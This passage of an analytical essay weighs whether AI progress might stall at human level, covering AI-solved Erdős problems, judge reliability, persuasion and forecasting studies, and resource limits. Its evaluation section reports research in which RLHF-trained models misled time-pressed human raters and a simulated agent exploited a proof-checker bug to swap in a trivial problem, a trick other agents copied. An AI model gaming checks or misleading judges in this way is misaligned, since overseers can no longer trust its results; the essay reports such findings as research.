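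### Open problems in mathematics

Testing a model on unsolved problems is a practical version of the test with old texts, because the model's training text ends before anyone knows the answers. Mathematics is the best source of such problems. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of them, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a human found it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

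Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 mathematics problems. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It has an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access, and it gets one attempt at each problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and the other four models solved none.

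Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000, and Astra solved five problems at least once. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while most of the rest remained unsolved after 172 attempts, so its successes were not lucky guesses. Some failures may be due to the formal language, Lean, in which proofs can be much longer. When an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem earlier in the year, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI.

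That release came on 6 October and contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. An unreleased model produced them, and OpenAI said that almost all came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's own count, the model therefore succeeded on perhaps one in ten, and nobody outside the company knows how hard the others were.

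The quality of the results varies. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most to be right or repairable and some to contain serious errors. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would settle how closely a computer can approximate the answers to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the day of the release one of the biggest in the history of mathematics in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

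OpenAI has also made larger claims. In September it published a proof that solutions to a form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published result is narrower than the announcement. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* describes a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI also claims to have shown that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, makes mathematical sense.

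In late November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports both. A day later came a claim about the multiplication of two square grids of numbers. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the number of steps would grow as the size of the grid to the power of 2.25 and no slower, where mathematicians had thought a power close to 2 might be possible. The latest reports up to early December give this picture of the checks:

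| Claimed result | Machine check | Human check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Lean proof | Hardly anyone understood the proof on 7 October | Aaronson |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean code passes but does not match the paper | A Cambridge team thinks the code does contain a solution | Hindustan Times |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | Lean proof | Reviewers include two of its original authors, who certify nothing yet | SMARTmania |
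| Yang–Mills theory | None published | Five physicists are studying the unpublished 1,147 pages | Hindustan Times |
| VP ≠ VNP | Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's proof | No full check on record | Root.cz |
| Grid multiplication | Lean proof of a narrower claim | None announced at publication | *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* |

A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the statement matches what the paper claims. Someone has to read both to check. Still, one genuine solution to an open problem would refute the strict imitation limit, and there are now many with computer-checked proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) made much the same point before most of these results appeared.

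It is harder to say whether they break the abstraction barrier. In August, OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of Astra, and said there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from the recent literature without proper credit, so those two look like recombinations of existing ideas. Several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions), which Root.cz takes as a sign that AI now creates general mathematical tools. From outside, a new concept would look like a common framework across several old problems, but specialists have hardly begun to study this one, and it may also turn out to draw on earlier human work.

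Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model also posed some of the problems in the October release itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these problems, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI hasn't commented. If the mathematicians are right, the model did a part of research that people usually regard as a matter of taste.

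The line between recombining old ideas and forming new ones may also be too vague to support a forecast. Newton built on Kepler and Galileo, and most good mathematicians never introduce a concept that outlives them. An AI that can prove conjectures that defeated every specialist for decades is not very limited in mathematics, even if it only recombines old ideas. It could still be limited in the sciences, which, unlike mathematics, need evidence from the physical world.

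### When nobody can judge the work

The evaluation problem is the most serious of the three claims, and the mathematical results partly support it. Training needs a judge, and a judge of fixed quality becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

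$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. When half the answers are right, 98% of those it accepts are right, but when only one in a thousand is right, that share falls to about 5%. Training on its verdicts then mostly rewards convincing errors, even though the judge is no worse at rejecting wrong answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect in an experiment. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better answer. After RLHF, models were no better at the tasks, but people with limited time approved wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about a long text and 18% on programming. Ding and Wang argue more generally that an imperfect judge limits how much a system can learn from its own attempts.

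Experts have trouble with the new mathematics as well. OpenAI submitted answers to ten research problems in February, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) the company admits that one proof it had thought likely to be correct was wrong. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician found a paper from the October release so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. An older OpenAI model called one of the most prominent results a serious hallucination when asked about it, so a weaker AI isn't an obvious substitute for the expert.

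The paper on grid multiplication also contained a result that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, a lower limit on the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check that all the items in a list are different. Researchers had sought such a limit since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outsiders spotted it after the paper appeared, and that one of them thinks it may matter more than the main result. People's failure to recognize the result's value didn't prevent the model from producing it.

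The main reply to the evaluation problem is that checking is often much easier than doing. Any club player can see who won a game between two chess programs rated 3500, and Lean can verify a proof that no person understands. Where such a check exists, the *f* in the formula is close to zero and progress doesn't depend on human judgement.

The check must be sound, though, because training pushes systems towards whatever passes it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected without being asked to, warned the others and tried to alert the organisers. Genewein and colleagues take this as a hint that AI could help monitor AI, provided the agents who object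 have somebody to report to and can't be persuaded to drop their objections.

No check like Lean exists for general ability. Genewein and colleagues see two ways to measure it. One is to have AI create new tests, but nobody knows how to make a finite set of tests measure general intelligence rather than a collection of skills. The other is to score systems on an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but success is rare and takes a long time to show. They consider it a serious possibility that an evaluation crisis will slow AI.

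### From checkable fields to the rest

A plateau across most tasks therefore remains possible if success in mathematics doesn't carry over. In *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Harvey (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in August that results in a field with checkable answers don't show general scientific reasoning. Some evidence supports his caution even within checkable fields. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave Astra a record 170 on its mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Strength in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee the lead in programming, and is even less of a guarantee in diplomacy. METR's finding that models could design no useful tests of AI is further evidence that success in mathematics may not carry over.

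A model that learns to break a problem into parts, notice its own mistakes and start again can use those habits on a legal argument as well as on a proof. They would make it more reliable and more thorough, but it still has to learn from people which of two careful legal arguments a good judge would find stronger.

Most work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a poem. Medical treatments, investments and forecasts can eventually be judged by their results, but the results may take years and depend a good deal on luck. AI can still learn from them, only more slowly, so its ability in these fields seems likely to grow slowly. In management or philosophy there may be no standard that everyone accepts, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to be far better than the best person. AI research is mixed. Researchers can measure whether a change makes training faster,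 but choosing which idea to pursue takes judgement, though later measurements can help show whether the choice was good. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, since the attack either works or doesn't.

In the yearly model, a 50% chance that something ties AI to the human level gave about a 30% chance that AI stops within a range three orders of magnitude wide. For work that a machine can check, the results of 2026 should lower the probability of a tie substantially. If it falls to 10%, the chance of a stop is 17%. For work that only people can judge, there is little reason so far to change the 50% estimate.

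## Whether intelligence beyond ours achieves much more

AI could keep improving for decades and still get results not much better than those of skilled people, just as a cold lasts about a week whoever treats it. People already do some tasks nearly as well as they can be done, and other tasks depend on events that nobody can predict, however intelligent. If most important tasks were like this, results would plateau even while ability kept improving.

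If we define a human-level plateau by performance on tasks, we can't distinguish a limit on machines' ability from a limit on how well the tasks can be done. Suppose the best people already do 60% of the tasks on a list about as well as anyone could. Machines would then never rise above the human range on most of the list, which meets the definition, even if they were as far above us on the other 40% as they are in chess. To detect a plateau in ability, we need tasks that can be done better than the best person does them.

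### How much room a task leaves

Some tasks have no headroom, meaning room for improvement above the human level. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives noughts and crosses as the classic example. Every game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and a bright child can learn to play without mistakes in an afternoon, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Useful objects can also have little headroom. Grace suggests that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so a machine that improved them twice as fast as human designers would make little difference. Grace guesses that the tasks that will matter most have a lot of headroom, but says this isn't obvious.

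In chess, how much room there is above human skill depends on the measure. Ratings suggest a great deal, since they give even Carlsen at his peak almost no chance against the best programs. Handicaps, where the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, suggest less. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that when a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage. The figure has since risen to 2.4 pawns, while a queen is worth eight or nine. So a machine that is nearly unbeatable from an equal start still can't make up for a few missing pieces. Grace makes the same point about the wider world, where money, allies and legal rights also count, and where AI systems may start with few of them.

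Weather forecasts run into a limit of another kind. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they swamp the forecast. If an error starts at size $e_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, the time it takes to reach a size $E$ that makes the forecast useless is

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by only twenty days, and a million times as precisely by forty. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones, so the gains would be even smaller. Grace doubts that AI can predict the weather much further ahead than people can. But a limit on prediction limits achievement only where success depends on the prediction. People can keep a house dry by putting a roof on it, for example, without knowing which day it will rain.

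### Why better thinking might add little

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still normal technologies. They accept that AI can far outperform people at tasks like chess, where human limitations are severe, but think there are few such tasks in the real world. At many other tasks, they argue, much of the error comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the smallest error possible. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

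Barak and Edelman apply similar reasoning to long-term planning in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They assume that AI will far surpass people in many fields, but expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. An engineer can test a bridge design before construction, but a company has to follow a strategy for years before it knows whether the strategy was good. They argue that the world is so unpredictable over such periods that an elaborate plan does little better than a simple rule. They expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

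Their evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests, on which the heads of firms with at least 250 employees score 0.85 standard deviations above the average, members of parliament 0.7 and doctors 1.2. Their argument is that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the average.

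These figures are weak support for the claim. In the same data, the average for chief executives rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest, so the ability the tests measure does seem to matter. Boards also want experience, ambition and contacts, and hardly anyone who has all of these will also be in the top 0.1% on a test. It is also not clear that engineers and scientists work only towards short-term goals. One commenter on the essay mentions Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The plan's value became clear only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

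A long-term plan also needn't depend on predicting particular events. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that nobody can name the President of the United States 25 years from now, but that national borders and the ranking of countries by wealth change slowly enough to forecast. A planner can rely on what changes slowly and react quickly to everything else, and machines are good at reacting quickly.

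Barak and Edelman also argue that training will struggle to produce good long-term planners. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps on 37% of its attempts, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000. It then has almost no successes to learn from. This would limit how good systems become at planning, rather than how much better planning achieves. But the time horizons METR measures have kept growing, so developers have found ways to train systems for longer tasks, although a working week is still far shorter than the years a company strategy takes.

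In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vinding objects to using the word "intelligence" for both cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. We might improve them sooner, but Vinding notes that most of our machines already work at 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. The efficiency of a machine at 40% can increase by a factor of at most 2.5, and that of a machine at 15% by a factor of less than seven. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly.

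The engine figures show that some technologies are near their limits, but vaccines and mathematical proofs can improve without more efficient engines. The growth figures are more relevant, though they come from a time when people using computers did most of the thinking.

Grace attributes most of human success to shared knowledge. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the oceans. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. An AI somewhat better than the best scientist might therefore speed up one project noticeably without replacing a whole society's research.

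That is a good argument about a single system, but it has little bearing on a million copies. Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing what others know and at working together. Grace also allows that in some fields the best individual sets the limit for everyone. If no mathematician alive can solve a problem, society can't solve it either, so the first machine that can has surpassed everyone, even though it is only slightly better than the best person. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are results of this kind.

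### People who have the same tools

The comparison changes again if people can use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it, since using tools is part of what makes people intelligent. Grace gives the example of a system that draws by itself. It would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image generators.

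This is the right comparison for a contest between people and a hostile AI if the people have tools as good as the AI, but it can be misleading as a measure of human ability. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. A person who plays whatever the program recommends is as strong as the program, but this strength comes from controlling the program and doesn't measure how much people can contribute.

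### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested a way to combine these arguments. Economists use "marginal return" to mean the output that one more unit of labour or capital adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence. Its marginal return is high where a shortage of thinking limits progress and low where the limit is something else, such as data, time for experiments, or permission from other people.

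For a project that needs both thinking and waiting, the effect is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share $s$ of the time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, two of them spent thinking and ten on laboratory work and trials. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut this to ten years, making the process 1.2 times as fast. Better thinking could do much more. If one candidate drug in ten works, a company has to test ten on average to find one that does. Better judgement that raised the success rate to one in two would reduce that to two. Amodei expects that, in general, obstacles like these will limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that it will gradually find ways round them.

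A small advantage can also matter a great deal if it recurs. If better judgement gives one of two otherwise evenly matched rivals a 54% chance of winning each contest, that rival has a 76% chance of winning more than half of a hundred contests, and a more than 99% chance of winning more than half of a thousand. This assumes that the contests are independent and that the weaker side never adapts or obtains the same AI. Grace imagines brilliant virtual prosecutors facing equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers, in which case trial outcomes would change little. In competitive fields, the results depend on who has the better system at least as much as on how good the systems are.

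Speed and scale produce results too, even if no single decision gets better. A system with the judgement of an ordinary good lawyer could advise the many people who can't afford one.

### Persuasion

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says events have falsified, or soon will falsify, their claims about forecasting and persuasion. The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 written conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them to support it, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were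 chatting with a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

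| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, it led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than AI. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24%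 to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group they talked to.

AI moved opinion about 2.7 times as far as ordinary people did, which is a large margin. Its margin over the coached debaters was moderate, at about 1.4 times as far, but well beyond what chance would explain. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

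In the fourth experiment, participants talked to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. When participants had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either.

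AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Thirteen averages can't establish the cause, but together with the test of limited length and speed, they are good evidence that the amount AI writes explains its advantage.

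These results fit a plateau in the quality of argument, but they also show why it might matter little. The machines were no more persuasive per sentence than a world champion, but they changed opinions more because they wrote more sentences. The tie at human speed doesn't prove that the debaters had reached the limit of persuasion. The researchers had told the AI to persuade people with information, a strategy that suits long replies, and a system trained to persuade in fifty words might do better. The experiments also used models older than today's best. On the other hand, all the persuaders were strangers who could only type, and a friend or a good speaker in the same room might do better than any of them.

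Barak and Edelman had doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since people can seldom talk a child into giving up a toy. But AI now has a clear advantage over skilled people, at least in changing political opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds if taken literally, because it concerns acts against a person's own interest. People lose nothing by stating an opinion, and donating at most a pound to a children's charity is very different from handing over a password or sabotaging an employer. But their broader claim, that trained people are already about as good at such tasks as anything can be, looks wrong for written persuasion. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, appeared in September 2025, before the experiments began. They planned to publish a book on the subject in 2027.

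### Forecasting

Forecasting fits their view better. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe world politics as unfriendly to algorithms, because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases resemble a new one. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

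$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

Skill can remove the first part of the score, which comes from the forecaster's error, but not the second, which comes from the event's uncertainty. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a good forecaster says 60%. The forecaster's expected score is 0.01 + 0.21, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an expected score of 0.21, which is the best possible but only 0.01 better.

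Reports of AI that forecasts better than people have been wrong or premature before. Commenters on *AI forecasting bots incoming* disputed one such claim because the developers had tested their system on past events, and it might have found articles that revealed the outcomes. In May 2025, a journalist published an article titled *Why humans are still much better than AI at forecasting the future*.

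By 2026 the gap had become much smaller. Astral Codex Ten gives approximate scores on a scale loosely based on results from Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs contests between AI systems and people. GPT-4 and the average person both score 0, and a perfect forecaster would score about 100.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Best AI model without special software | 20 |
| Average forecast of a crowd | 25 |
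| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40 to 50 |

Some of these scores are guesses, and those for the specialised AI systems come from an employee of FutureSearch, a company with an interest in the result. If the scores are about right, AI beats the crowd but is still slightly behind professional forecasters, so it is too early to call this prediction false.

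It is harder to know how far AI could surpass the professionals. Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study, thinks that it may level off near them. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on films' takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, using rules such as salary caps to make teams more equal. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Markets improved on this by 0.04 for sport, while professionals on Metaculus improved on it by 0.13 with questions mostly about world politics. A forecaster who was always 70% sure and right 70% of the time would improve on it by 0.04, and one who was always 86% sure and right 86% of the time would improve on it by 0.13. World politics therefore seems less subject to chance than football, although the choice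 of questions affects both figures.

Astral Codex Ten then makes three guesses about the highest score AI could reach. If AI gains as much over the best people as markets gained over simple models, it will reach 56. If it gains as much as the best human team, Samotsvety, claims over ordinary professionals, it will reach 65. If the best forecasters are as far from perfection as chess champions seem to be, it could reach 85. For an event that is going to happen and that a good prediction market puts at 50%, AI systems with these scores would give average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%. The post estimates a probability of about 70% that AI ends up far beyond the best human forecasters.

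Even the largest of these gains looks small for a single question, but a bank or a government makes thousands of decisions that depend on such estimates. The true chance $q$ also depends on what a forecaster can find out. An official who has just finished counting the votes knows an election result that is still uncertain to the public. Similarly, a machine that reads local newspapers and company accounts in every language may know things that no team of professionals does, and so remove some of the error that seemed due to chance. Forecasting contests also test only questions that somebody has thought to ask, so their scores would not show the advantage of a better forecaster that might warn of a new pandemic before anyone had thought to open a market on it.

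## What could halt progress, and at what level

The yearly model used an invented 5% chance of a lasting stop. A better estimate has to start from the possible causes: shortages of data, money, chips or energy, methods that prove inadequate, research that becomes too hard, and a decision to stop. A stop counts as a human-level plateau only if it lasts thirty years and begins while AI is in the human range. Unless something ties the stop to that range, it would have to happen there by chance, and at the present rate of growth AI may cross the range in as little as two years.

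### Data, money, chips and energy

Each generation of language models has needed more text, and people don't write it fast enough to keep up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues also expect high-quality text to run out within the decade. Naively training models on their own output doesn't solve the problem, because repeated rounds can make them level off or get worse. Developers can instead let a model work longer on each answer and train the next model on the better answers, or they can collect data from simulations. This works well in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly. Chan and colleagues note that in fields such as biology the feedback may be slower,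 noisier and more expensive.

Of all the shortages, a shortage of text is the most clearly linked to the range of human ability, because text runs out at about the point where models have learned most of what people have written down. It would probably slow AI a great deal in some fields and hardly at all in others. A complete stop seems unlikely, since deployed systems keep producing new data about what succeeds.

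Money will soon limit AI progress. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports a 77% rise in these companies' planned capital spending for the year. If spending kept rising at that rate, within seven years it would exceed the current annual output of the United States, about $30 trillion, so growth in investment has to slow well before then.

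Funding could also collapse. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still pay for most of their spending. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Investors who expected more may lose patience. But this danger is greatest before AI reaches human level, because a system that can do most office work would have an enormous market. Funding would run out near human level only if customers were unwilling to pay for anything better than a competent system. The amount companies pay for the best lawyers and engineers suggests that they would pay for better AI too.

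Limits on chips and energy have no obvious connection with human ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between memory and processors, or from chip to chip, can eventually take longer than the computing itself, so that each added chip contributes less. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating data centre, at about 946 megawatts. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a site that doubled its power every year would need about as much as the whole country after nine years. The AI companies' combined demand would strain the supply sooner. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a pause of several years is quite plausible, but it is hard to see why a shortage of chips or power would last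 for thirty.

A shortage of inputs would also leave other sources of progress in place. The earlier estimate was that hardware and algorithms would still add 0.65 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year if investment stopped growing. That may be too optimistic, because algorithms seem to improve faster when companies keep building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 2.5-fold yearly gains at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If algorithms and hardware each improved 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, and AI would cross a range of two to eight orders in six to 23 years. That is still too fast for a thirty-year plateau, which would require shortages to coincide with a near-halt in hardware or algorithms. Shortages alone are therefore not very likely to cause such a plateau, although a slowdown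 in the coming decade is very likely.

### Methods that fall short

Progress could also halt if present methods can't produce general human ability at all. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's combination of pretraining, further training and longer thinking is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing abilities they list include learning after training, keeping track of unlimited amounts of material, and making sound decisions in changing situations. Many researchers are trying to add them.

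Other faults may be more fundamental. Models invent facts, follow hostile instructions hidden in a text, and are bad at recognising what they don't know. Genewein and colleagues say that newer models have improved on all of these, but they don't rule out that fixing one of them will require a major change, such as giving up training on large fixed collections of data. Even the best systems still have these faults. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

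If these faults keep AI from reaching the human range at all, progress will have stopped too early to count as a plateau near human level. A partial failure is more relevant because it could explain a stop within that range. For example, a system that knew every textbook but couldn't learn on the job might stay at the level of a brilliant newcomer, better than the median practitioner at some tasks but permanently worse than a surgeon with twenty years of practice.

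How long a plateau would last depends on how quickly somebody finds a better method. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne remark that doubts about data and scaling may matter more for the next few decades than for the millennia they consider. A thirty-year plateau falls within that shorter period, so these doubts deserve more weight here than in their paper. Still, the two "AI winters", when funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, each lasted far less than thirty years, and far more people now work on AI. Genewein and colleagues think a ceiling would drive researchers to look for a new approach, though nobody can forecast when they would find one.

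### Harder research

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published evidence that new ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. As Thorstad summarises it, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by increasing its research effort about 18-fold.

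Thorstad adds examples of falling research productivity in other fields. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where after a while only the clever fish near the bottom remain.

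Genewein and colleagues also expect AI research to get harder, but they think the number of researchers could grow much faster than the difficulty. Training a person takes years, whereas a company with an artificial researcher as good as a human one could go from one copy to twenty within hours by diverting computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many copies for the same money after about fifteen months. The semiconductor industry took 43 years to achieve the same increase in researchers. They limit the argument to the thinking part of research, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

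Thorstad replies that the easy discoveries are gone no matter who is looking. This is true, but progress need not slow if research effort grows faster than difficulty, and his main example suggests that it could. Chips doubled in power every two years for 43 years, an improvement of about three-million-fold, while the effort needed to sustain that pace rose only 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in proportion to the power of the chips they designed, there would have been far more of them than the work required.

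The calculation is not a forecast, because chip factories are slow and expensive to build, and ideas in AI may run out faster than ideas in chip design did. The 18-fold figure is a good reason to expect slower growth if machines can't do the research. Once they can, it is not evidence that progress must fade, though people often quote it that way.

The growing difficulty of research is a weaker reason to expect a stop at human level. Thorstad concedes that it may not seriously threaten work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past present knowledge. Getting from the level of a good professional to just above the best living one may be a jump of that size.

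### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement would make AI progress less likely to plateau at human level than at any other level. AI can take over the work of AI researchers only when it is about as good at that work as they are, so progress would get an extra boost within the human range. Whether that boost can sustain itself depends on the rates involved.

Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They then ask what happens to A if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed:

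$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{E}$$

The exponent E combines two effects. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. With a fixed number of people and chips, the percentage growth of A declines as A rises if E is below 1, stays constant if E is 1, and increases if E is above 1. Progress can continue with E below 1, but companies have to keep adding people and chips to maintain the pace.

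To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for acceleration as a product of three factors:

$$r \times a \times b > 1$$

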